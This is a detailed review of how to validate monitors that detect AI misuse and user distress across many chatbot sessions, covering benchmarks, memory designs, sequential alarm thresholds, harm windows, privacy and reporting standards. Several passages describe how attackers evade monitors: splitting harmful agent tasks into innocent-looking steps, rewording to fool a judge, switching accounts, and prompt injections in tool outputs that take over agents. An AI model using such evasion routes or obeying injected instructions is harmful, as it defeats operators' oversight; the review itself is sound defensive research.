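The original version hardly tests detection across sessions, because a judge given one session at a time caught every attack. But that judge also raised false alarms on 12 of the 28 benign histories (43%).

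On the reworded version, the monitor with bounded memory caught 19 of 26 attacks (73%, exact 95% interval 52% to 88%), and the single-session judge caught 14 (54%, interval 33% to 73%). The intervals overlap between 52% and 73%, so the two designs could have the same true sensitivity.

Because both designs judged the same histories, the attacks on which they disagreed are more informative than whether their intervals overlap. The memory caught six attacks that the single-session judge missed, and the judge caught one that the memory missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time. The memory also caught seven attacks that the whole-history reader missed, and missed one that the reader caught. A split at least that uneven would occur 7% of the time if those two were equally good. These results are weak evidence in the memory's favour.

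Azarafrooz also lists which attacks each design missed, so the 26 can be divided by whether any single session still gave the attack away.

| Design | Caught when a single session gave the attack away (14) | Caught when none did (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 14 | 0 |
| Whole history | 8 | 5 |
| Bounded memory | 13 | 6 |

The bounded memory's lead over the whole-history reader comes almost entirely from the 14 attacks that didn't require linking sessions. On the 12 that did, the bounded memory caught six and the whole-history reader caught five. The bounded memory seems good at keeping a revealing session from getting lost, but there is little sign that it is better at connecting pieces of an attack that each look harmless.

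The paper gives conflicting counts of the attacks that the judge missed after the rewording. One passage states that 14 attacks had no flagged sessions and 12 still had at least one. The results instead list 14 attacks as caught and 12 as missed. The paper names all 12 missed attacks, so 12 is probably the right count.

There are other reasons for caution. Azarafrooz, the sole author, works for a security company, Intrinsec AI. All the histories are synthetic, and Claude models did both the judging and the rewording. The rewording targeted the single-session judge, but nobody tried to get past the memory's cutoff, so the comparison probably makes the memory look better than it is. The model reading the memory had a different prompt, and the paper doesn't establish how much that contributed. The false-alarm rates rest on 14 histories each, so the memory's true rate could be anywhere from 5%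 to 51%, compared with the measured 21%. Even zero false alarms in 14 histories would be compatible with a true rate of 23%. Azarafrooz acknowledges the small samples and asks readers to treat every number as directional.

The memory also never filled up. It had room for 50 messages, and the attack histories contained only 22 to 40, so it never had to drop any. Any advantage it had came from the cutoff for entering the memory and perhaps from the prompt. These histories don't test how well the design works once it has to drop messages. A student who sends a chatbot ten messages a day would fill such a memory in 25 days if a fifth of them passed the cutoff.

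### Why can more text lower detection?

On the reworded version, the monitor that read the whole history missed six attacks that the same model detected from a single session. The histories were not too long for it to read, since the longest took up 15% of Claude's context window, the amount of text a model can read at once.

Giving the best possible monitor more sessions can't make it worse, because it could ignore everything except the session that reveals the harm. In Xu's formula, adding sessions can raise the total variation distance but never lower it. The loss must therefore come from how real models use what they read.

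Xu measured a loss of this kind even in single exchanges. Nine language models checked whether an assistant had given a user somebody else's data. In the easiest condition, where the leaked value was of the wrong type (such as a blood group in place of a delivery address), the models averaged 60.9% and a 20-line program scored 100%. In a related comparison, telling the models to check whether the value suited the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The models already had the necessary information, but they needed to be told what to look for. A monitor checking 60 sessions for unspecified harm has the same problem on a larger scale.

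Longer inputs can themselves reduce a model's performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though the models could retrieve all the relevant information and the input stayed well within their stated limits. Placing the evidence immediately before the question did not prevent the drop. These were 2025 models and none of the tasks was monitoring, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

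Azarafrooz proposes a further explanation, that a model giving one verdict on a long history classifies it as routine because most of it is routine, with only a few oddities. This is plausible, but CSTM-Bench did not test it directly by varying the amount of harmless material around each attack.

More context helps when most of it is relevant. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on individual agent runs in which a user had split a harmful task into parts. With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless runs, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful runs, and a monitor that saw the whole run so far caught 96%.

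One possible remedy is to have a model copy out the relevant passages and then judge only those. *Context Length Alone* recommends something similar for long tasks in general. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, a monitor of this kind caught 93% of the split-up tasks, about the same as monitors that read everything. But those were single runs, and the remedy might help more over months of conversation.

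### From single runs to many accounts

Early work on split-up tasks covered only single runs. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 harmful agent tasks divided into innocent-looking steps. Splitting the tasks cut GPT-4o's refusal rate from 50% to 10%. Language models used as monitors distinguished malicious from harmless sequences with up to 86% accuracy, but adding unrelated harmless steps lowered that accuracy drastically. Better prompts and panels of several monitors did not reliably help, and more capable models were not consistently better monitors.

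Later results suggest that harm within one run is easier to detect than it seemed, though acting on the detection may be harder. The 96% that Pramod and colleagues report is not directly comparable with the 86%, because the tasks and measures differ. They also found that even the best monitor raised its first alarm at a useful moment in only half of the harmful runs. A monitor that did very well on split-up tasks was no better than guessing when the harmful instruction came from a tool's output instead of the user. Asking it to judge the agent's actions rather than the content of the conversation fixed this, with almost no loss in detecting split-up tasks.

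It remains unclear whether stronger models make better monitors. Xu found no clear relationship across nine models, but a sample that small could reveal only a large one. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) did find a benefit from a larger model when monitors judged users instead of single prompts. The researchers simulated users with 10 to 400 past queries and kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts in a memory. The chance of ranking a harmful case above a harmless one rose from 0.76 for single prompts to 0.79 for users with a small guard model, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a much larger general model.

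The same study shows that the memory should keep the most suspicious prompts rather than the most recent, because a monitor that reads only the latest queries drops a harmful one once enough harmless ones follow it. Keeping the most suspicious prompts made the monitor more robust, but a large share of harmless queries still raised its false alarms considerably.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, also linked requests from different accounts. Their monitor scores each request, groups it with others of similar meaning, and calls a second model when a group contains enough suspicious material. The team hid simulated cyberattacks in recorded harmless traffic. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks while refusing 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor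 caught 75% with a similar refusal rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, their monitor caught 66% of attacks and the standard monitor caught 55%, with 1.5% of harmless conversations refused.

According to the paper, the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, although these gains are about the same size. In the larger stream, a refusal rate of 1.5% would mean refusing about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations. Real traffic probably contains far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each part of an attack.

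### What does linking sessions require?

To link sessions, an operator has to know which ones belong together, keep some information from each, and decide when to delete it. Each of these requirements causes monitors to miss some harm, and a benchmark that supplies complete histories can't measure those misses.

Monitors usually rely on a stable account to tell which sessions belong together. The university has stable accounts because students log in with their student number. A public chatbot may not, since anyone can open a second account or use it without logging in. Suppose a monitor catches 73% of harmful histories when they are complete and none when they are broken up. If 30% of harmful users change accounts partway through, its real sensitivity is 51%, but a test on complete histories would still give 73%. Shared accounts cause the opposite error. If two housemates use one login,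 and one asks about medication doses while the other writes a bleak short story, the monitor may combine their sessions into one alarming history.

The 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues groups requests by meaning, so it doesn't need users to keep the same account. This approach suits cyberattacks, because the parts of an attack serve one goal no matter who submits them, but it doesn't suit suicide risk, because similar remarks from ten students are not evidence about any one of them. People who misuse an agent also have a stronger reason to change accounts than a student in distress does, so linking requests by account suits mental-health monitoring better than misuse monitoring.

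Even with a stable account, the operator can link only the sessions it has kept. If recognising a series takes three sessions, and students delete 30% of their conversations at random, all three remain 34% of the time. Automatic deletion has a similar effect. If someone requests the parts of a phishing campaign a month apart, an operator that deletes logs after three weeks never holds two parts at once.

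Keeping short summaries instead of full logs reduces what the operator stores but can discard the evidence. For example, a session in which a student mentions that she has given away her guitar might be summarized as "talked about music". The detail would then be missing when something she says later makes it significant.

Keeping old evidence indefinitely can cause false alarms. For example, a student who recovered from a crisis in her first year should not set off alarms in her third. Six people spent two months attacking the 2026 monitor and found, among other weaknesses, that ambiguous items stayed in its memory too long and caused false alarms. The monitor's developers responded by removing duplicates and showing the second model only the most suspicious items in a group.

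A common compromise is to give old evidence less weight over time. Suppose each worrying session adds 2 points to a user's total, the total halves every four weeks, and the monitor raises an alarm at 10 points. A user with one such session a week passes 10 points in the tenth week, but a user with one every four weeks never gets beyond 4, so the monitor will never detect the slower pattern. A validation therefore needs test histories longer than the monitor's memory.

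### The privacy objection

A monitor that links sessions has to keep a record of what each person said, while one that checks each session separately can delete it afterward. If the record holds only the most suspicious fragments, it is by design a collection of the worst things people said, and most of those people will be harmless. Suppose the university has 100,000 users, 150 of them in danger, and the monitor keeps fragments from the 5% who seem most worrying. Even if that group includes everyone in danger, 4,850 of the 5,000 people on file (97%) are not in danger.

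Pramod and colleagues describe monitors as a form of surveillance. In one of their tests, the agent refused the user's harmful request before doing any harm, yet monitors built on most of the models flagged 28% to 48% of such runs. The team counts these as false alarms because no harm followed. An operator looking for persistent misuse might disagree, since a refused attempt is still evidence about the user. But people object to operators keeping this kind of record.

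Many companies already store conversations, so linking them adds analysis but no new collection, as defenders of linking can point out. The analysis still adds risk, because a ready-made list of the most troubled students is more dangerous to students than 100,000 unread logs. The list could leak, or a parent, an employer or the police might ask for it.

The operator can limit the damage to privacy by storing scores instead of text, deleting them at the end of term, and letting people read the conversations only after an alarm. These measures are sensible, but some of them lower the monitor's sensitivity because, as the guitar example shows, discarding text can also discard the evidence. An operator that adopts them should measure the monitor's performance with the protections switched on.

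Consent resolves much of the conflict for mental health. A student may want someone to notice if she gets worse over a term, and she can agree to that in advance. Consent doesn't help against deliberate misuse, because an attacker will decline. The case for linking sessions without consent then has to rest on the severity of the harm. That case is much stronger for attacks on hospitals' computers than for rude messages, and it doesn't justify searching everyone's conversations for signs of sadness.

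Surveillance can also make the monitor less effective. If students learn that the chatbot keeps a record of their darkest remarks, some will stop making them. The monitor would then miss those students, but its sensitivity, measured on the remaining conversations, would look as good as before.

### Tests on real users' histories

No published study appears to have validated a multi-session monitor on labelled histories of real users. CSTM-Bench is synthetic, and Brown and colleagues' 2026 test placed simulated attacks among recorded conversations. The audit of Ash used real traffic, but its reviewers labelled individual sessions. Moore and colleagues' delusion logs are real and span many sessions, but they come only from people who reported harm, so they can't be used to measure false alarms.

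Linking sessions has uncovered real misuse. Brown and colleagues (2026) describe a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which attackers used its coding agent against about thirty targets and disguised the work as small, innocent tasks. Anthropic identified the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions, but nobody knows how many similar campaigns it missed.

Privacy is one obstacle to a proper validation, since researchers would need people's complete histories and permission to read them. Another is the time needed to read them. The participants in the delusion study had about 250 conversations each, so at five minutes per conversation, one history would take about 21 hours. Reading 72 harmful histories, the minimum needed for a lower limit of 95% on sensitivity, would take about 1,500 hours, and reviewers would still have to read enough harmless histories to measure specificity.

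## How should a monitor that checks repeatedly set its threshold?

A monitor that checks the same person many times should set its threshold for the whole period of monitoring, because even a low error rate per message can make a false alarm likely over thousands of messages. Suppose the university's monitor scores every message and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. If a student sends 2,000 harmless messages during her degree and the errors are independent, the chance that the monitor flags her at least once is 1 − 0.999^2000, or 86%. To keep that chance at 1%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless message in 200,000. By the rule of three, confirming such a low rate would require testing the monitor on about 600,000 harmless messages with no false alarms.

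### Repetition compounds both errors

Repetition also makes a weak detector look strong. If a monitor catches 30% of harmful messages and its misses are independent, it has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of catching at least one of ten. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, an essay from the time of Claude 2 and GPT-4, uses this arithmetic to propose a defence against bioterrorism. It assumes that an attacker needs at least 100 answers from the AI and that people can audit the most suspicious 0.1% of queries. A monitor that catches only 5% of the attacker's queries would then have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of 100 queries. But false positives accumulate too. If the monitor flags 0.1% of honest biologists' queries, about 9.5% of the biologists who send 100 queries will have at least one audited.

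The essay concedes that the defence fails if a user can consistently evade the monitors. This is also the main weakness of the 97% figure, because the same person writes all ten messages. If she uses slang the monitor doesn't recognise, or a private code like the Ash user's, the monitor will probably miss every message for the same reason. The table shows three monitors that each catch 30% of harmful messages.

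| How the misses are distributed | Users caught after 10 harmful messages | After 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches 30% of every user's messages | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| It catches 60% of messages from half the users and none from the rest | 50% | 50% |
| It catches every message from 30% of users and none from the rest | 30% | 30% |

A test on separate messages can't distinguish these monitors. The operator has to run each monitor on each user's full message history and count how many users it flags at least once.

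False alarms also cluster, which helps the operator. If all the false alarms in the university example came from 1% of harmless students, the monitor would wrongly flag at most 1% of them, however many messages they sent. *FLAME* (Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a moderation filter for a medical chatbot with an initial false-positive rate of 1% per message. If errors were independent, 4.9% of five-message sessions would have had a false alarm, or 9.5% if the filter also checked the replies. In production, the share of sessions with a false alarm was only about 1.8 times the per-message rate. The team attributes this to real users mostly staying well away from forbidden topics. Clustering of errors in a few sessions would have the same effect, and the paper doesn't separate the two explanations.

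Medical screening has better data on repeated false alarms. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, analysed nearly three million mammograms from 903,495 women. With digital mammography, 8.2% of annual examinations led to a false-positive recall, and the estimated chance of at least one in ten years was 56.3%. Independent errors would give 57.5%, which is remarkably close. (The ten-year figure comes from a statistical model, since the average woman in the data had 3.3 examinations.)

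The same formula can also be far off. In *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms*, the false-positive rate was 4.1% at the first screen, which would compound to 34% over ten screens if it stayed constant. The estimated cumulative rate was only 18.2%, because the rate fell to about half after the first screen. Women with a history of a lump had a cumulative risk of 45.2%, compared with 17.2% for the others. An operator can therefore use the independence formula for a first estimate, but needs real users' histories to measure how its own monitor's false alarms accumulate.

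Compounding false positives can also distort research on chatbot use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) usually counted a conversation as positive if a classifier flagged any part of it, so long conversations were more likely to be counted by mistake. The correction is to calculate the chance that at least one flag would appear among a fixed number of randomly chosen messages. If that number is ten, a conversation with 2 flags in 200 messages counts as about a tenth of a positive. This makes long and short conversations comparable in statistics, but it would be a bad rule for raising alarms, because it discounts a single real disclosure in a long conversation as heavily as a false flag.

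### Adding up evidence with a CUSUM chart

A monitor can avoid many false alarms by waiting for several flags to accumulate. The standard method is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which Page introduced in 1954. It keeps one running score for each user, raises or lowers it after every session, and never lets it fall below zero:

new score = max(0, old score + ln(P₁/P₀))

P₀ is the probability of the session's result if nothing has changed, and P₁ is its probability if the user is in trouble. The log-likelihood ratio, log(P₁/P₀), is positive when the result is more likely if the user is in trouble than if nothing has changed.

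Suppose the university's monitor flags 5% of an ordinary student's sessions and 30% of the sessions of a student in trouble. Each flagged session adds ln(0.30/0.05), or 1.79, to the student's score, and each unflagged session adds ln(0.70/0.95), or −0.31. The alarm threshold is ln 100, or 4.61. If a student's first, third and fourth sessions are flagged, the score goes from 0 to 1.79, 1.49, 3.28 and then 5.07, which raises an alarm. If the monitor flags only every seventh session, the six unflagged sessions after each flag bring the score back to zero.

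Once a student's flagged share has risen to 30%, her score gains on average

0.30 × 1.79 − 0.70 × 0.31 = 0.32 per session

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one result reveals about which of two distributions it came from. Dividing the threshold by it gives the approximate delay, 4.61 / 0.324, or about 14 sessions. If the share rises from 2% to 10% instead, the average gain is only 0.084, because rare flags carry little information even when they become five times as common. The delay is then about 55 sessions, so a student who opens the chatbot twice a week would have been in trouble for about six months before the alarm.

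The threshold also limits false alarms. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) gives the standard guarantee that a threshold of *h* leads to an average of at least e^*h* observations before a false alarm. With a threshold of ln 100, the average is at least 100 sessions. This guarantee is very cautious here, since solving the equations for every value the score can take gives an average of about 1,000 sessions before a false alarm. The same calculation gives an average of 13.7 sessions before a true alarm.

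If 1,000 harmless students each have 60 sessions in a term, the chart raises about 60 false alarms. Alerting a counsellor to every flagged session would produce 3,000 false alarms, with at least one for 95% of these students. Raising the chart's threshold by ln 10 cuts its false alarms to roughly a tenth but delays a true alarm by about seven sessions.

### When the change is smaller or slower than expected

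These delays are calculated assuming that the share jumps to the expected level, that sessions are independent, and that the ordinary share is 5% for everyone. The chart's performance falls quickly if the rise is smaller than the one it is designed to detect.

| Actual share of sessions flagged | Average number of sessions before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 30% | 14 |
| 20% | 27 |
| 15% | 49 |
| 10% | 132 |
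| 5% (no change) | 1,000 |

When fewer than 14.6% of sessions are flagged, the unflagged sessions lower the score by more than the flagged ones raise it, so an alarm requires a chance run of flags. If the university doesn't know how much the flagged share will rise, it should design the chart for the smallest rise worth catching.

The table also shows that the chart will raise false alarms about harmless students with an unusual baseline. If the monitor flags 15% of a nursing student's sessions because she asks about overdoses for her course, a false alarm will come after 49 sessions on average. Estimating each student's baseline from her own early sessions would avoid this, but it would treat distress as normal for a student who was already in trouble when she started.

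Simple counters have the same kind of assumption built in, though it is unstated. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) analyses counters that AI agents use to decide whether a stored answer is still reliable. It proves that any counter with a floor at zero and fixed scores for successes and failures is a CUSUM chart for some particular change. A counter that adds one for each failure and subtracts one for each success is designed for a jump in the failure rate from 5% to 95%. When the rate rose from 5% to 25%, a chart with suitable weights detected the change after 41 uses, while the equal-weight counter took 5.7 times as long. In the university's chart, a flagged session should count about six times as much as an unflagged one.

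Gradual change delays the alarm further. Suppose a student's flagged share climbs steadily from 5% to 30% over 50 sessions. Her score has no upward trend until about session 20, when the share passes 14.6%. If the score then followed its average exactly, it would reach the threshold around session 49, although a chance run of flags would often trigger an alarm sooner. The 14-session figure therefore describes a sudden crisis much better than a slow decline. A chart that keeps updating its baseline from recent sessions may never even raise an alarm if the decline is slow enough, because the decline becomes part of the baseline.

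Real sessions are not independent either. A bad week can produce four flags in a row for a student who is fine by the next Monday, so false alarms may come more often than once in 1,000 sessions. The university can check this by running the chart on the histories of students who turned out to be fine and counting the alarms.

### Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm

Even a well-designed CUSUM chart will flag almost every harmless user who stays long enough. An operator that wants to limit the share of harmless users it ever flags can use an e-process. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) defines this as a non-negative running quantity whose expected value, if nothing is wrong, is at most 1 whenever one stops to check it. It is like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets on each session being flagged, at odds that are fair if the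 user is harmless. If the odds are fair, her chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 1%, by Ville's inequality. Setting the alarm threshold at 1/α therefore limits the share of harmless users ever flagged to at most α, no matter how often the monitor checks.

For the university, the gambler multiplies her money by 6 after each flagged session and by 0.74 after each unflagged one. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios whose logarithms the CUSUM chart adds up, and £100 corresponds to the chart's threshold of ln 100. During quiet periods, the CUSUM score returns to zero, but the gambler keeps losing money. After 40 ordinary sessions, she typically has about £0.0003 left. If the student's flagged share then rises to 30%, she takes about 39 sessions to reach £100, compared with 14 for the CUSUM chart to reach its threshold. The university could shorten this delay by starting a new bet each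 term, but that would allow a 1% chance of a false alarm per student per term.

An e-process does not require sessions to be independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) assumes only that, when nobody is attacking the system, the chance of a harmful event never exceeds the reference rate, whatever happened before. Because the later rate is unknown, the paper spreads the bet evenly over many possible rates. With 60 possible rates, each gets a sixtieth of the starting money, so in the worst case the bet on the correct rate has to grow 60 times as much before the alarm.

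A simpler approach sets one fixed threshold from past examples. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested this with a method called risk control. Their monitor receives a safety score after each step of a model's output and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold. To choose the threshold, they run the monitor on complete sequences with known labels. If *n* of these are safe and the monitor would flag *k* of them at any point, the threshold is acceptable when

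(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest tolerable share of safe sequences that the monitor ever flags. They then use the most sensitive acceptable threshold. With 199 safe conversations and a limit of 5%, it may flag at most 9. For a limit of 0.1%, an operator needs at least 999 safe conversations and a threshold that flags none of them.

Because the method counts whole sequences, it accounts for repeated checks within a conversation without assuming independent errors. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular operator could exceed the limit by chance. A stricter version keeps the rate below the limit for all but a chosen share of calibration sets. With 199 conversations and 95% confidence, it allows only 3 flagged conversations instead of 9. The method can also limit the share of unsafe sequences that the monitor misses, but a single threshold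 can't guarantee that both error rates are low. In the paper's tests on mathematics, a low limit on misses led to many false alarms.

Schirmer and colleagues compared their thresholds with two versions of *E-valuator* (2025), which turns the same scores into an e-process. They tested both methods on models' mathematics solutions, individual harmful replies, and multi-turn conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful output. A version of *E-valuator* caught the most unsafe sequences in the conversations, while the fixed thresholds caught the most among the individual replies. One version of *E-valuator* exceeded its false-alarm limit on a weak model's mathematics solutions. This may be because its theoretical guarantee requires the true likelihood ratios, which *E-valuator* has to estimate from data.

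The fixed thresholds raised their alarms earlier in every test. Part of this advantage may arise because the paper averages delay only over the unsafe sequences each monitor caught. On mathematics, the e-processes caught more errors, and if the extra ones were hard to spot, catching them late would raise their average delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which tries to find the point where a language model starts making things up, uses a fairer comparison. It adjusts all detectors to the same average time between false alarms, then counts a missed case as the longest possible delay.

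The method mattered less than the quality of the score. The monitors caught over 90% of wrong solutions at a false-alarm limit of about 30% when the score came from a separate model trained to check mathematical steps, but around half when the score was the generating model's own confidence.

### When live traffic differs from the calibration set

Risk control assumes that the calibration sequences and the live ones come from the same distribution. Schirmer and colleagues state this assumption but do not test what happens when it fails. Conversation length alone could break the guarantee. Suppose the university calibrates its monitor on conversations of 10 messages and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. If students later write conversations of 100 messages and the errors are independent, the monitor will flag about 40% of the harmless ones. The false alarm rate would also rise if the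 university calibrated a threshold on one term of each student's history and then applied it to a whole degree.

The content of traffic can also change. Harmless students may write more gloomily during exams, so a threshold set in September could produce far more false alarms in May. An e-process would not prevent this. If the ordinary flagged share rises from 5% to 10%, the bets are no longer fair and the 1% limit no longer applies. *E-valuator* also relies on likelihood ratios learned from calibration data, which may be out of date.

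A limit on missed detections is even more fragile, because attackers can change their behaviour in response to the monitor. If the calibration set contains last year's attacks, the guarantee covers only attacks drawn from the same mix.

### Did the alarm come in time?

A monitor can flag nearly every harmful run but flag it at the wrong moment. Pramod and colleagues at Oxford built their misuse benchmark to measure the timing of flags. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In most of them, either the user splits a harmful task into parts, or a tool's output, such as an email the agent reads, contains an instruction that takes over the agent (a prompt injection). The benchmark also includes harmless runs and runs in which the agent refuses.

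Each harmful transcript has a labelled harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes with the tool call that carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. The table gives results for four monitors that used Google's Gemma 4 model. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a monitor ranks a harmful run above a harmless one. The other columns give results with false alarms limited to 10% of harmless runs.

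| Monitor | AUC, split-up tasks | Flagged at any point | First flag in window | AUC, injections | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message only | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
| Whole run, judging the conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | none within the limit |
| Whole run, judging the agent's action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
| Extracts relevant quotes, then judges them | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

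On split-up tasks, the monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing. AUC depends only on the highest score in each run, regardless of when that score occurred. Most of the badly timed flags were early, partly because the monitor checks repeatedly. A monitor that scores 60 messages before the agent does anything harmful has 60 chances to raise its first alarm too soon. Raising the threshold can improve the timing but reduce the share of harmful runs caught. The paper therefore chose a separate threshold for each measure, so a single threshold may not achieve both numbers in a table row.

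The paper's timing results are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the timing threshold on the same runs it used for scoring. When the team chose the threshold on separate runs, credit on split-up tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

However, the window also penalizes some useful alarms. The monitor that judged the conversation often flagged the user's request just before the agent agreed to it. Such flags count as early, although an operator would probably welcome the warning. When the team started the window four messages earlier, the five monitors it tested this way gained 14 to 27 points of credit. Other early flags were harder to defend. Of the 21 that the team inspected, many concerned preparatory steps that caused no direct harm, and one was raised when nothing harmful had appeared.

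The window's opening is also uncertain. Language models labelled it for the split-up tasks, and when a different model relabelled 40 of the transcripts, it chose the same message in 67.5% of them. A difference of one or two messages matters little when the window is long, and the median window for these tasks was 10 messages. The median for injections was only 2, but there the team could determine the opening from how it had built the attack.

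### Could slow psychological harm have a harm window?

No published study appears to have defined a harm window for psychological harm that develops over many sessions. An agent that emails stolen passwords leaves a record of when it completed the harm, but clinicians could disagree by weeks about when a student's dependence on a chatbot began. If models agreed exactly on the start of agent misuse in only two thirds of transcripts, agreement on the start of dependence would probably be much lower.

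A more practical window would cover the period when someone could help. It could open at the first session after which a clinician, reading only the history so far, would want to contact the user, and close at the last session after which contact would still have a reasonable chance of preventing a specified event, such as a relapse. For the student who stops her antidepressant, the window might open when she says she is taking a break from whatever makes her foggy and close when her symptoms return.

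Reviewers would have to read the sessions in order and record a judgement after each one, because knowing that the student later relapsed would make her remark about a missed dose look much more alarming than it did at the time. There is some evidence that clinicians can do this over short periods. In Sword Health's test, researchers could compare the turn at which psychologists first saw risk with the turn at which the monitor first flagged it. But those were single simulated conversations about a user in danger, and it is easier to say when that kind of risk first appears than when a friendship with a chatbot starts to replace other people.

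Several clinicians should independently date the opening of the window, and the evaluator should keep their disagreement in the score. If three clinicians choose sessions 12, 18 and 30, an alarm at session 20 is timely according to two and early according to one. Recording it as two thirds of a success is more accurate than averaging the dates and treating session 20 as the exact opening. The closing date is even harder to set, because it depends on what would have happened if someone had intervened. Evaluators may have to use the date of the relapse instead and report how many days earlier the alarm came.

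An early alarm also does less harm here than in agent misuse. Stopping an agent at message 1 prevents legitimate work, but little is lost if a counsellor checks on a student three weeks before anyone else would have worried. Evaluators could therefore give partial credit for early alarms when the response is gentle. They would also have to run the monitor on harmless histories of the same length, since a monitor that flags every student in her first session would otherwise get credit for every student who later got worse.

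Evaluators don't need to date the onset if they compare two monitors on the same histories. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar rule for models whose performance deteriorates in long dialogues. An alarm within 33 turns of a planned change counts as a detection. It counts as an early warning only if it also comes before the alarm that tracks the model's accuracy directly, the monitor stays within its false-alarm limit, and both conditions hold across different models. The university could similarly compare its history-based monitor with an ordinary crisis classifier that checks each session alone. If the history-based monitor raises its alarm at session 20 and the crisis classifier first reacts at session 34, the counsellors gain 14 sessions. If both react to the same explicit message, storing the student's history gives the counsellors no extra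 time.

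## What should a validation report state, and when does it expire?

A validation report should describe the test cases, the labels and the exact version of the monitor in enough detail for an operator to judge whether the result applies to its own traffic. Medicine has a standard for this, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), which lists 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test's accuracy should report. Bossuyt and colleagues wrote the list for medical tests but have also found most of it useful for studies of tests that detect adverse events during monitoring. They stress that sensitivity and specificity "are not fixed test properties", because both vary with how patients present and which tests those patients have already had.

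STARD-AI, an extension for AI, appeared in September 2025 (EQUATOR Network's register of reporting guidelines, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). It has 40 items, 14 of them new (*AUDIT-AI — STARD-AI 2025 reporting checklist*). The new items include reporting who labelled the data and how experienced they were, whether the test cases have the mix expected in real use, and whether anyone can audit the AI's outputs afterwards (*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*).

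### What to report

A validation report for a monitor needs some items that neither list includes, because a monitor checks the same person repeatedly and its alarm can be correct but late. The table adapts the medical items to monitors, with invented entries for the university's monitor.

| Item | Entry for the university's monitor | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One session | Reading a rate per session as a rate per student |
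| Definition of harm | The student discloses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Comparing monitors that look for different things |
| Source of labels | Two counsellors who could not see the monitor's verdicts, and a third for disagreements | Mistaking agreement with the monitor for accuracy |
| Number of harmful cases | 200 | Treating a handful of successes as proof |
| Sensitivity at the threshold in use | 80% (74% to 85%) at a score of 7 | Quoting a threshold that nobody uses |
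| False-positive rate | 0.2% of ordinary sessions (20 of 10,000) and 10% of confusable ones (30 of 300) | Hiding false alarms behind easy harmless cases |
| Assumed base rate | 0.15% of sessions | Carrying precision over from a test set full of harm |
| Check of unflagged sessions | One miss in 3,000 random sessions out of 99,485 | Counting only the misses that another program noticed |
| Follow-up and time to detection | One term, with the typical alarm three messages after the disclosure | Giving credit for alarms that come too late |
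| Versions and dates | Chatbot, monitor model, prompt, threshold and memory settings | Applying an old result to a changed system |

The report needs two false-positive rates because easy harmless cases make any monitor look good. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016), in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, warn that comparing severe cases with healthy people can inflate a test's accuracy. Testing a monitor only on explicit suicide threats and requests for recipes can inflate its accuracy in the same way.

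The mix of harmless traffic also affects what share of alarms are true. In 100,000 sessions, the university's monitor would catch 120 of the 150 harmful ones. If all the harmless sessions were ordinary, it would also raise 200 false alarms, and 38% of its alarms would be true. If 2% of the harmless sessions were confusable with harmful ones, such as a session asking for help with an essay on suicide in *Hamlet*, it would raise 395 false alarms, and 23% of its alarms would be true.

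Evaluators should fix the threshold and the pass mark before the test. If they choose whichever threshold does best on the test cases, the published sensitivity will probably be higher than the monitor achieves on new cases. Cohen and colleagues cite a review of 126 diagnostic studies from 2010, of which 88% had stated no clear hypothesis, such as a minimum sensitivity. They add that the right pass mark depends on the test's role, since ruling out disease requires very high sensitivity and confirming it requires very high specificity. A monitor's report should therefore state what happens after an alarm.

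Publishing a checklist doesn't guarantee that researchers will follow it. After the first STARD list appeared in 2003, studies reported only 1.4 more of its items on average, according to Bossuyt and colleagues. The team that filled in the STARD-AI checklist for a study of acoustic features left nine entries blank, including the planned sample size, the error analysis and whether the outputs are auditable.

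### Four published monitors

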